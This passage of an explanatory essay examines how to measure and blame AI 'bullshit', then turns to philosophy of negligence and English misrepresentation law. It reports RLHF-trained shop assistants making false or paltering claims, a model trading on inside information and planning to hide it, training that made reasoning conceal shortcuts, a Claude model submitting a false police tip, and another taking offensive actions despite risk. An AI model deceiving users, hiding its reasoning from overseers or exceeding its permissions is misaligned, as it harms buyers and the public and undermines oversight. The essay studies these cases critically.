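MASK asks whether a model contradicts its beliefs. Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether its beliefs make any difference to what it says, which is closer to Harry Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares two numbers for each statement. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

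BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over a set of statements. To calculate it, take the average belief for the statements that the model claims are true and subtract the average for those it claims are false. Divide by the standard deviation of all the beliefs, then multiply by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that its claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they have almost no relation to them.

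Suppose an assistant's beliefs that four phones support 5G are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it says "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others. Its average belief is 0.85 for the "yes" answers and 0.15 for the "no" answers, a difference of 0.7. The standard deviation of all four beliefs is about 0.354, and half the answers are "yes", so the correlation is (0.7 / 0.354) × √(0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.99. The index is therefore about 0.01. The table also shows the results for other answers.

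| Phone | Belief | Sincere | Too eager | Consistent liar | Selective liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | 0.65 | −0.99 | 0.14 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The consistent liar has the same low index as the sincere assistant, as Liang and colleagues intended, since Frankfurt's liar also pays attention to the truth. The sign of the correlation distinguishes the liar from the assistant.

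The selective liar is a bigger problem for the index. It lies about the second and third phones and tells the truth about the others, perhaps because the shop is overstocked with the third. Its index is 0.86, even though it may have consulted its beliefs every time. A high index can therefore come from strategic lying as well as indifference.

The index is undefined for an assistant that says "yes" about every phone, because there are no "no" answers to compare. It therefore can't measure the clearest case of an assistant whose answers ignore the facts. It is also undefined for an honest assistant in a shop where every phone supports 5G. The formula also doesn't cover "I don't know", which is the right answer when the record is blank.

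Poor measurement can also produce a high index. If the estimates of belief were random numbers, the model's claims would hardly correlate with them, even if the model was sincere. This is less of a concern in the shop experiment, where Liang and colleagues found that RLHF hadn't made the estimates much less accurate.

Their results for larger models are less convincing. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gives advice or recommends products, they report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. The correlations printed beside these figures are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87. This is probably a misprint, because correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would match the reported indices. A more serious problem is that the researchers used only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund, and recorded whether the assistant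 disclosed it, so an assistant that left out the risk had the same *y* as one that denied it. Also, if a model correctly believes in nearly every drawback, its beliefs vary too little for a correlation to reveal much.

### What RLHF changed

In the shop experiment, the researchers varied the record for the cheapest of three products, so that an honest "no" would be as disappointing as possible. The table shows Llama-3-8b's answers before and after RLHF.

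| Product record | Assistant says yes | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Blank | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| No | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the record was blank, the assistant usually admitted before training that it didn't know, but afterwards it did so less than 10% of the time. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The assistant had become less sensitive to the truth but not completely indifferent to it, since it still said "yes" much more often when the record showed that the answer was "yes" than when it showed "no".

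Evaluators gave the trained assistant's answers the top rating more than 80% of the time, although the answers led to worse purchases. The most harmful technique after training was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The original model named the two products that had one. The trained model recommended a cheaper product whose filter type wasn't specified, said it "may meet your requirement", and pointed out that a corded cleaner can't run out of battery. A test that only compares beliefs with explicit claims could miss this, because the assistant never claimed the product had the filter.

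On BullshitEval, Liang and colleagues also found more paltering, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims after RLHF, but the increases were smaller, about 8% to 10%. They used another language model to identify each type. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but the human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The figures for false claims about product features are more reliable, because the researchers could compare each claim with a record.

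Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, gave similar results. Its false claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the record was blank and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it read "no". *The Polite Liar* goes beyond such results by claiming that RLHF in general rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. But people can reward accuracy when they can check an answer, and xAI's results suggest that developers can train for honesty directly. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on customers' first impressions can make an assistant say false things it has the information to avoid.

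*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, instructing versions of Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen to tell the truth, lie or bullshit when answering multiple-choice questions. All three answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, but they interpreted the instruction to bullshit in different ways. They generally wrote the least reasoning when telling the truth. Since the models were following instructions, the results don't show what they would do after being rewarded for pleasing customers. Testing that would require training a current model on the same kind of ratings and then varying the product record.

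### Reading intent into behaviour

Even a good measure of belief wouldn't show that a model intended to deceive anyone. Researchers often look for evidence of intent in striking individual conversations. Summerfield and colleagues warn against this, comparing recent work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky would learn sign language. When Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. A simpler explanation than grammar was that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

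Summerfield and colleagues think that some research on AI makes similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and describing behaviour in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that AI systems can't scheme. CICERO's excuse about its girlfriend is an anecdote that needs a comparison between how often it made such excuses when they helped it to win and how often it made them when they didn't.

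The shop experiment is a better test because it varies the record and compares the assistant before and after training. But its results also have a simpler explanation than an intention to deceive. The assistant may have learned that "yes" gets good ratings, much as Nim learned that signing got him oranges. Liang and colleagues use "effective intent" to mean the outcomes that a model prioritises. The term reasonably describes what the training produced, but a model can have effective intent without intending customers to believe something false.

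Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is uncertain evidence of intent because it can leave out what influenced the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models hints that often changed their answers, and the models mentioned relying on the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Similar caution applies to an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, in which a model managing a share portfolio traded on inside information. Before reporting to its manager, the model sometimes wrote that it couldn't admit this and would have to avoid raising suspicion.

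Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on a model released that October. During training, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to models' written reasoning as well. To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

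The run was small, and it involved shortcuts in solving tasks rather than lies to customers. But the result suggests that the shop's assistant shouldn't be cleared just because its reasoning contains no plan to mislead. If its developers had penalised it for writing down such plans, it might have learned to leave them out and still tell the firm that the phone supports 5G.

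## Blame without intent

People often blame others who they are sure meant no harm. In version B of the phone case, where the record is blank, a human salesperson might say "yes" without ever considering that the phone could lack 5G, unlike Marcia Baron's reckless manipulator, who notices a risk. The buyer still loses £600 and may well be angry with the salesperson. Philosophers disagree about whether such anger is ever justified and, if so, what justifies it.

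### The dog in the car

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009), a book about responsibility without awareness, gives the example of Alessandra, who drives to school on a hot day to collect her children. She leaves the family dog, Sheba, in the van because the pick-up never takes long. This time she walks into a dispute about a punishment that takes hours to sort out. She forgets about Sheba, and it never occurs to her that she is putting the dog in danger. When she returns, Sheba is unconscious from the heat.

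Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold a *tracing view* that would excuse Alessandra. On this view, people who do wrong in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance, which depends on something they did or failed to do earlier. If they were ignorant then too, we have to go back another step, and they are to blame only if we eventually reach a moment when they knowingly did wrong. Alessandra had no such moment, because leaving the dog for a few minutes seemed harmless. She would have had one if she had remembered Sheba halfway through the argument, realised that she ought to go out to the van, and stayed to finish her point.

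The tracing view is hard to reject if we accept that ignorance is normally an excuse. But it excuses many people, since most of us never decide to be thoughtless. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that someone deserves blame. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they think one of the premises must be false.

Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith focus on what an act shows about a person's regard for others. In Arpaly's view, people can deserve blame for caring too little about what matters morally, even if they don't realise they are doing wrong. Smith argues that forgetting can show this too. If you forget a close friend's birthday, they may reasonably take it as a sign of how much the friendship matters to you. On this *regard view*, we need to know why Alessandra forgot. She may be to blame if she has always treated Sheba as a nuisance, but probably isn't if she adores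 the dog and was frantic about her child. A single lapse is weak evidence of how much she cares, because people also forget things they care about deeply.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that "I didn't think" was often a poor excuse. In a 1961 essay on negligence, he asked whether people who cause harm through thoughtlessness failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether they could have taken those precautions given their own capacities. Alessandra has an ordinary memory and had a fair opportunity to use it, so on this *capacity view* she is to blame however much she loves Sheba. Randolph Clarke takes a similar view of a man who forgets to buy the milk he promised to bring home. Sher adds that the lapse must come from the person's own attitudes and habits of mind, so someone who forgot because of a blow to the head would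 be excused.

One objection is that Alessandra couldn't have decided to remember Sheba, because she would have had to think of the dog first. Defenders of the capacity view can reply that we don't decide to notice a red light either, yet we expect competent drivers to notice it. The reply seems right, although it makes blame depend partly on luck, because with the same memory and habits Alessandra would have remembered the dog on most days.

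### What a speaker should check

Jennifer Saul applied the idea of negligence to speech in her 2018 essay *Negligent Falsehood, White Ignorance, and False News*. A *negligent falsehood*, in her sense, is a false claim by someone who may sincerely believe it but hasn't taken enough care over whether it is true. Saul had in mind people who pass on false news, or who repeat falsehoods that racism keeps in circulation, and who aren't lying because they believe what they say.

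The term also fits a salesperson who assumes without checking that all new phones support 5G. A buyer would have good reason to complain about him.

How much care a speaker owes depends on how much a mistake would harm the listener and how easily the speaker could avoid it. Suppose one phone in five with a blank record lacks 5G. A groundless "yes" to someone about to buy ten then has an expected cost of £120, a fifth of the £600 loss. The salesperson could avoid the mistake by taking a minute to look up the manufacturer's specifications or, more quickly, by saying "I don't know". The same "yes" to a friend idly curious about a phone in a film might need no checking. The salesperson also has a stronger duty than a passer-by would, because the buyer came to the shop for an answer to rely on.

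The three views differ on whether someone who falls short of this standard deserves blame. *The Wrong of Bullshit* suggests that being gullible or subject to a psychological bias could be enough for negligence. On Hart's account, we must also ask whether the person could have overcome the bias. Zimmerman and Rosen would ask whether the person had ever recognised the bias and knowingly did nothing about it.

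A standard of care also accounts for honest mistakes without mentioning belief. In version C, a salesperson who reads the record and repeats its error has taken reasonable care, unless he has reason to think that the shop's records are unreliable. The same applies to an assistant that follows the record, which is one attraction of the standard that Evans and co-authors later proposed for AI systems. But an assistant that falls below a standard doesn't necessarily deserve blame, since a smoke alarm with a flat battery also falls below a standard and we don't blame the alarm.

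### Who is to blame for the blank record

In version B, at least four parties could be to blame: the assistant, its developer, the shop that put it on its website, and the buyer who relied on it.

| View of blame | Assistant | Developer | Shop | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | No | If someone knowingly took the risk | If someone knowingly took the risk | No |
| Regard | Only if it can care about buyers | If it cared about ratings but not about buyers | If it didn't care whether the answers were right | No |
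| Capacity | Disputed | If ordinary testing would have revealed the problem | If a few trial questions would have revealed the problem | Perhaps a little |

On the tracing view, the developer and the shop can be to blame only if someone there earlier failed to do something they knew they should do. Suppose a manager at the shop knows that she ought to test the assistant before it goes live, but goes home early instead. She is to blame for skipping the test. Holly Smith pointed out in 1983 that it is harder to explain why someone like her should also be to blame for what happens later, which she neither wanted nor expected. She may be to blame only for skipping the test, or partly to blame for the £600 as well. If it never occurred to anyone that the assistant needed testing, then nobody is to blame on this view.

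On the regard view, blame depends on the developer's priorities. A company would deserve blame if it rewarded pleasing answers because it didn't care what happened to buyers, but it might not if it cared a great deal and wrongly assumed that satisfied customers were well informed. On the capacity view, good intentions wouldn't be enough to excuse either the company or the shop, because someone could have found a phone with a blank record and asked the assistant about it.

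A buyer spending a firm's money should perhaps have checked the specifications, but the shop had invited customers to ask the assistant, and the buyer could not see that the record was blank.

The hardest entry in the table is the one for the assistant under the capacity view. Even after RLHF, the model in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment occasionally admitted uncertainty about a blank record, so in some sense it could say that it didn't know. Its tendency to say "yes" also seems to come from the assistant itself, as Sher requires, rather than from outside interference.

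Hart asked about capacity and opportunity because he thought it unfair to punish people for what they couldn't help. Developers had rewarded the assistant for the habit we are now criticising, and we would hesitate to blame a child who had been rewarded for it. But if nothing can be unfair to the assistant, we can't say that it had a fair opportunity or that it was denied one.

### Being corrected and being answerable

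On any of the three views, a model would deserve blame only if it understood why the answer mattered to the buyer and could let that reason govern what it said. The tracing view also requires the model to have known at some point that it was doing wrong. The regard view requires it to have concerns of its own, because otherwise we couldn't tell indifference to the buyer from having no concerns at all. If a belief is whatever state plays the right role in behaviour, perhaps a concern is too, and then a future model might qualify, but we have little reason to think that current AI shop assistants do.

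A model is *corrigible* if people can correct it by criticising it. For example, developers can collect complaints about false answers, train the model on them and release a version that makes fewer mistakes. Being *answerable*, in Angela Smith's sense, requires more than this. If I am answerable for something I said, you can reasonably ask me to justify it, because it reflects my own judgment about the reasons for saying it. I should then either defend that judgment or give it up.

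In a person, accepting a criticism and doing better usually go together. A salesperson who sees that he shouldn't have guessed will stop guessing for that reason. In a language model, either can easily happen without the other. When the buyer complains, the assistant may apologise, admit that the record was blank and explain why guessing was wrong. But unless the shop stores that conversation or uses it for training, the next buyer may get the same false "yes". Training can also remove the false answers without giving the model any reason to regard them as wrong.

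Children become answerable for their conduct partly because adults train them. So a model might be answerable for its good conduct even if that conduct comes from training. This depends on whether the model has come to treat the buyer's interests as a reason, and whether that reason, rather than the prospect of approval, now explains its answers. An apology in a chat is very weak evidence of this, because training can reward apologies too.

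### The responsibility gap

If the assistant can't deserve blame and no person knew what it would say, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does when they can predict and control it, but that the makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience gradually lose the ability to do either.

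Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* applies the argument to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it out didn't choose these targets. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. The same reasoning would imply that a phone shop shouldn't let the assistant answer questions about products.

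One reply is that people can often predict how frequently a machine will fail, even if they can't predict each failure. Nobody could have known which buyer would hear a false "yes" about 5G, but anyone who had seen results like those of Liang and colleagues would have known that some buyer would. Even Zimmerman and Rosen could blame a developer or shop that went ahead anyway, because it would be knowingly taking a risk. The reply doesn't help when nobody tested the machine, unless we accept that people can be to blame for not testing it.

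Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested in 2016 that society can set a level of reliability for autonomous weapons. If a machine falls below that level, whoever built or approved it may be at fault. If it meets the level and still hurts someone, there may be nobody to blame, as when a well-built bridge fails in a freak storm. Having nobody to blame is then less mysterious, because plenty of harm is nobody's fault. But people may disagree about where to set the level, and a buyer who is owed £600 may not accept that 99 correct answers out of 100 is good enough.

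Sven Nyholm disputes the idea that these machines act alone. Most automated systems work under people who choose their goals, monitor their performance and can switch them off, so he would look for responsibility among those supervisors. This fits the shop fairly well, since its staff can read the assistant's conversations and take it off the website, even if they can't explain why it said "yes". Maximilian Kiener argues that people can also close a responsibility gap by voluntarily taking responsibility. A shop that says "this was our mistake" and refunds the money has done something valuable, but customers of a shop that refuses to do this would still get no help.

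On the tracing view, the gap has little to do with machines. Nobody is to blame for what happened to Sheba either, because Alessandra never knowingly did wrong. On the capacity view, the problem is more often that several people are each slightly at fault. The developer may assume that each shop will test the assistant on its own products, while the shop assumes that the developer has already done so. The employee who keeps the records may not know that an assistant reads them. Any of them could have asked the others, but the blame each deserves may seem too small for a loss of £600.

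### Whether people blame the machine

Ordinary people seem readier than most philosophers to blame a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or a robot run by AI, and the harm occurred in only some versions. Participants rated wrongness and blame broadly the same for all three kinds of agent, and ascribed guilty mental states, such as knowledge of the risk, at similar levels. They were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, even when the researchers gave them that option.

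However, participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, although people usually blame one another more after a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have sensed that blaming the robot would excuse the humans behind it.

The pair's other experiment that year, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, suggests that this can happen. Its 347 participants read a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. They were more willing to call the system reckless when the story gave it more advanced abilities, and their blame for the system depended strongly on that willingness. As the system became more sophisticated, some of the blame appeared to shift to it from its human user. A shop that advertises its assistant as brilliant might therefore get less of the blame for what the assistant says, even if the shop tested it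 no more carefully.

The stories in both experiments involve a known risk, so they test whether people will call a machine reckless. The speaker in Version B may not notice any risk, and neither experiment tests whether people would blame it for that.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the homicide and had a form for tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe any suspect.

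The shop's assistant could have been right about 5G by luck, but Claude's statement could not have been true, because Claude had never been on the street and had nobody to recall. If Claude has beliefs, it can hardly have believed what it wrote. But it may have been writing a sample tip as part of a sample task, without considering that the form would reach real police officers. In that case it wasn't trying to fool anyone, and the charge against it would be carelessness.

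Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It hadn't banned submitting forms in general. A careful person would probably have seen that a made-up murder tip was destructive, but the people who wrote the instructions could have made this explicit.

The case for blaming Anthropic for the tip is strongest on the capacity view. Pages chosen at random are bound to include forms that real people read, so the testers could have foreseen the risk without foreseeing a homicide page in particular. They could also have banned submissions or used offline copies of the pages. The case is weaker on the regard view, because their list of prohibitions shows that they had thought about harm to outsiders. On the tracing view, they are to blame only if someone realised that the model might send strangers false information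 and let the test run anyway.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence doesn't explain the tip very well, because Claude had no rule against submitting forms to work around.

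Another Claude model, Claude Mythos 5, came closer to recklessness. While reviewing earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. If that acknowledgment counts as awareness of a risk, the model went ahead despite it. The wording of the Philadelphia tip shows no such awareness.

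Philadelphia's police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted it. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called it "unacceptable". When they looked for the tip, they found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

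The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or directing suspicion at an innocent person. This supports Anthropic's description of the real-world impact as minimal, and it would matter a great deal if anyone claimed compensation. It matters less in deciding blame, because the filter belonged to someone else and Anthropic couldn't have known it would catch the tip.

The delay is a separate fault in which the model had no part. Even if the tip was an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented, Anthropic had 81 days to look at what its model had sent. Failing to look resembles forgetting the dog. On the capacity view, a company that lets a model act on live websites should check afterwards what the model did there, even if nobody suspects a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms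 that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That is a sensible response to a failure of detection. The changes Anthropic is making to Claude's training address the submission of the tip.

Failing to report is different again, because once someone at Anthropic had found the tip and understood it, any further delay would have been a choice. If the company told the police as soon as it reasonably could, it is open to criticism only for finding the tip so late. But if staff knew for weeks and put off the call while believing they ought to make it, they knowingly did wrong, and even Zimmerman and Rosen would blame them.

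## Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation

A court can make a seller pay for a false statement, or take back what it sold, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. In English law, such claims usually come under *misrepresentation*, which covers false statements that lead someone to enter a contract. Courts class a misrepresentation as fraudulent, negligent or innocent, which determines what the buyer can recover. Suppose first that a human salesperson tells the firm that the phone supports 5G.

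### What every claim needs

The seller must have made a false statement of fact. "It supports 5G" is a statement of fact, while "your staff will love it" is a prediction or an opinion. Judges sometimes disagree about whether a statement is one of fact or opinion. In *Haycraft v Creasy* (1801), a man assured a trader "of my own knowledge" that a woman was safe to give credit to. One judge thought he had claimed to know a fact. The others thought that creditworthiness is a matter of opinion and that he had only stated his opinion strongly.

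The buyer must also have relied on the statement, so that it induced the contract. People are often unsure why they bought something. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords' leading decision on fraud, Lord Halsbury doubted that any investor could say which fact in a company's prospectus had persuaded him. In *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025), the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several other jurisdictions, decided that a buyer needn't have thought consciously about the statement. Claimants must still prove that the statement induced them to enter the contract, and the ruling is persuasive in England but not binding, according to *Ignorance is bliss*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm with the phones can easily prove inducement, since it asked about 5G and ordered when it heard the answer.

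### Fraud

*Derry v Peek* concerned a new tram company in Plymouth. An Act of Parliament allowed the company to run its trams with horses or, if the Board of Trade agreed, with steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus telling investors that the company had "the right to use steam", without mentioning the Board. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued five directors for *deceit*, the claim that lets a victim of fraud recover damages.

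The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said, but the House of Lords reversed the decision. In the main judgment, Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, makes it "without belief in its truth", or makes it "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as one way of lacking belief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. A false statement is not fraudulent if the speaker honestly believes it, even if they formed the belief carelessly. The Lords accepted that the directors honestly believed the company had the right to use steam. Lord Bramwell added that the full truth would have served the directors' purpose just as well, because they had good reason to expect the Board's consent.

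Bad grounds for a belief still matter as evidence, because if the belief is absurd enough, a court may conclude that the speaker never held it. But a person who sincerely believes something foolish does not commit fraud by saying it. Lord Bramwell called such foolishness "mental culpability", if there was such a thing, and distinguished it from moral culpability.

A speaker can be guilty of fraud without having any view on whether his statement is true. Lord Herschell reasoned that anyone who makes a statement for others to act on knows they will take him to believe it. If he doesn't, he misleads them about his belief. This resembles the argument that Michael, who had no idea whether the bridge was safe, deceived Gertrude about himself.

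A salesperson who reads "no 5G" and says "yes", as in version A, commits fraud. His motive is irrelevant, even if he only wanted to cheer the buyer up. The answer is less clear if he read the record last month and has forgotten it. Lord Bramwell thought the directors knew they needed the Board's consent but might not have had it in mind when they approved the prospectus. On that reasoning, a forgetful salesperson isn't fraudulent.

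In version B, where the record is blank, the result depends on the salesperson's state of mind. If he realises that he doesn't know and says "yes" anyway, he is reckless in Lord Herschell's sense and commits fraud. Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, Lord Herschell's test doesn't require a substantial risk, so the salesperson would be reckless even if nearly all phones with blank records had 5G. He also commits fraud if he suspects that the phone lacks 5G and avoids finding out, because Lord Herschell treated a speaker who "shut his eyes to the facts" like one who knew them. But if he sincerely assumes that every new phone supports 5G, he is at most negligent.

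A victim of fraud can undo the contract, claim damages or do both, as the consumer organisation Which? explains in *Misrepresentation Act 1967*. Damages are meant to put the buyer in the position it would be in if it had never bought the phones. The firm paid £2,000 for ten phones worth £1,400, so it can recover £600. If it also spent £50 on cases that fit no other phone, it can recover that too. If it returns the phones and gets its £2,000 back, it no longer has the £600 loss and can claim only the £50.

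These damages don't compensate the firm for missing a good bargain. Suppose the phones would have been worth £220 each with 5G. If the shop had promised 5G as a term of the contract, the firm could sue for breach and recover £800, the difference in value between what it should have received and what it got. A misrepresentation claim doesn't need such a promise, but the firm would recover only £600.

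### Negligence

Lord Herschell reached his conclusion reluctantly. He thought there was a good case for making company promoters pay for careless statements, but he left that change to Parliament. Parliament later changed the rule for prospectuses, but other careless speakers remained fairly safe from liability. As the Privy Council described the old position in *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company Limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970), a speaker without a contract or a special relationship of trust had a duty to be honest but no duty to be careful. In *Low v Bouverie* (1891), for example, a lender asked a trustee what debts a beneficiary had already secured on his share of a trust. The trustee mentioned some but forgot six mortgages, although they were all listed in a document he could have checked. He didn't have to pay the lender because he had been honest.

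This changed in 1963 with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. Hedley Byrne's bank asked another bank whether one of that bank's customers was financially sound. The second bank gave a misleadingly favourable answer, which the court assumed was careless, and Hedley Byrne lost money by relying on it. The House of Lords held that a speaker can owe a duty of care without a contract if he has assumed responsibility for what he tells the listener. Hedley Byrne still lost the case, because the second bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

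The listener's reliance must also be reasonable, as the UK Supreme Court emphasised in *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018). A borrower's solicitor emailed the lender to say that her client was repaying its whole loan, when it was repaying only part. The lender gave up its security without checking its file and lost almost £370,000. The court called her email grossly careless but held that she owed the lender no duty, because a commercial lender could be expected to check the terms of its own deal. The firm buying phones is in a much better position, because it can't see the shop's records and the shop has invited it to ask.

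A person who owes a duty of care can breach it despite trying hard. The Privy Council held that a banker who gives a reference below the usual standard isn't excused by having done his "honest best". A salesperson's good intentions wouldn't excuse a groundless "yes" in version B either. The measure of damages is again the buyer's loss. In *Esso v Mardon*, an oil company negligently told the future tenant of a filling station that the station would sell 200,000 gallons a year. According to a report in the *Estates Gazette*, a property magazine, the tenant recovered what he had lost by taking the station, not what he would have gained if the forecast had been right.

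A buyer who sues under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* doesn't have to prove a duty of care or negligence. The section applies when a misrepresentation by one party to a contract leads the other to enter it and suffer a loss. The seller must pay damages as if the statement had been fraudulent, unless he proves that he "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" it was true up to the time the contract was made.

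Reasonable grounds can be hard to prove even with a respectable source. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), the manager of a company that hired out barges overstated how much they could carry. He had relied on his memory of a figure in Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work, but the figure was wrong. Papers the company held gave the correct figure, and most of the judges held that the company hadn't proved reasonable grounds for his belief. A shop that relied on its product record in version C might lose in the same way if it had the manufacturer's specifications in its files.

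The legal database PacLII's annotated copy of the Act cites *Royscott Trust v Rogerson* (1991) for the rule that courts measure damages under section 2(1) as they do for fraud. Judges have since questioned whether an honest but careless seller should owe the same damages as a fraudulent one. While the rule stands, the firm has little reason to accuse the shop of fraud, because it can recover the same £600 without proving dishonesty.

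The shop might try to protect itself by warning customers that its answers may be wrong. Hedley Byrne lost its case because of such a disclaimer. But under section 3 of the Act, a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation has no effect unless the party relying on it shows that it was reasonable. If the shop encouraged customers to ask about 5G before ordering, a warning in small print on the order form probably wouldn't be reasonable.

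### Innocent misrepresentation

In version C, the salesperson reads "yes" in a normally reliable record and repeats it, so he believes what he says and has reasonable grounds for it. The firm can't claim damages as of right, but it can *rescind* the contract, which means undoing it and returning both sides to where they started. The firm returns the ten phones and gets its £2,000 back.

In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), Redgrave, a solicitor, told a prospective partner, Hurd, that his practice brought in £300 a year. E-Law Resources' *Redgrave v Hurd (1881) 20 Ch D 1* recounts that the true figure was £200 and that Hurd had declined an offer to look at the accounts. Hurd's claim for damages failed because he hadn't alleged that Redgrave knew the figure was wrong. But the court let him out of the contract, reasoning that a seller shouldn't benefit from a statement he now admits to be false. Hurd's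 failure to check didn't count against him and, if anything, showed that he had relied on what Redgrave told him.

Lord Herschell recognised the same rule in *Derry v Peek*, saying that a buyer who seeks rescission needs only to prove the misrepresentation, "however free from blame the person who made it". Since 1967 the buyer has been able to rescind even after both sides have performed the contract, so delivery of the phones doesn't prevent rescission.

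In *Newbigging v Adam* (1887), Lord Justice Bowen explained that rescission reverses the rights and obligations created by the contract, not every other consequence of making it. Otherwise it would amount to damages. The firm therefore couldn't recover the £50 it spent on phone cases. The Student Lawyer's *Misrepresentation pre post 1967* lists obstacles to rescission. The buyer loses the right to rescind by choosing to keep the contract after learning the truth or by waiting too long. A court will also refuse if the parties can't return what they exchanged or if someone else has acquired rights in the property, as when the firm has sold the phones.

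Undoing a sale can be wasteful, so section 2(2) of the Act lets a court keep the contract in force and award damages in place of rescission when the misrepresentation wasn't fraudulent. The court must weigh the buyer's loss if the contract stands against the seller's loss if it is undone. Suppose the firm's staff have scratched the phones, so the shop could now resell them for only £90 each. If the contract stands, the firm loses £600. If the court undoes it, the shop refunds £2,000 and gets back phones worth £900, losing £1,100. A court might reasonably leave the phones with the firm and award it £600.

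The firm can't insist on this. Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission* says that section 2(2) is the only way under the Act to get damages for a misrepresentation that wasn't negligent, and that it seems to be unavailable if the buyer has already lost the right to rescind. A buyer who sells the phones before discovering an innocent mistake may therefore get nothing.

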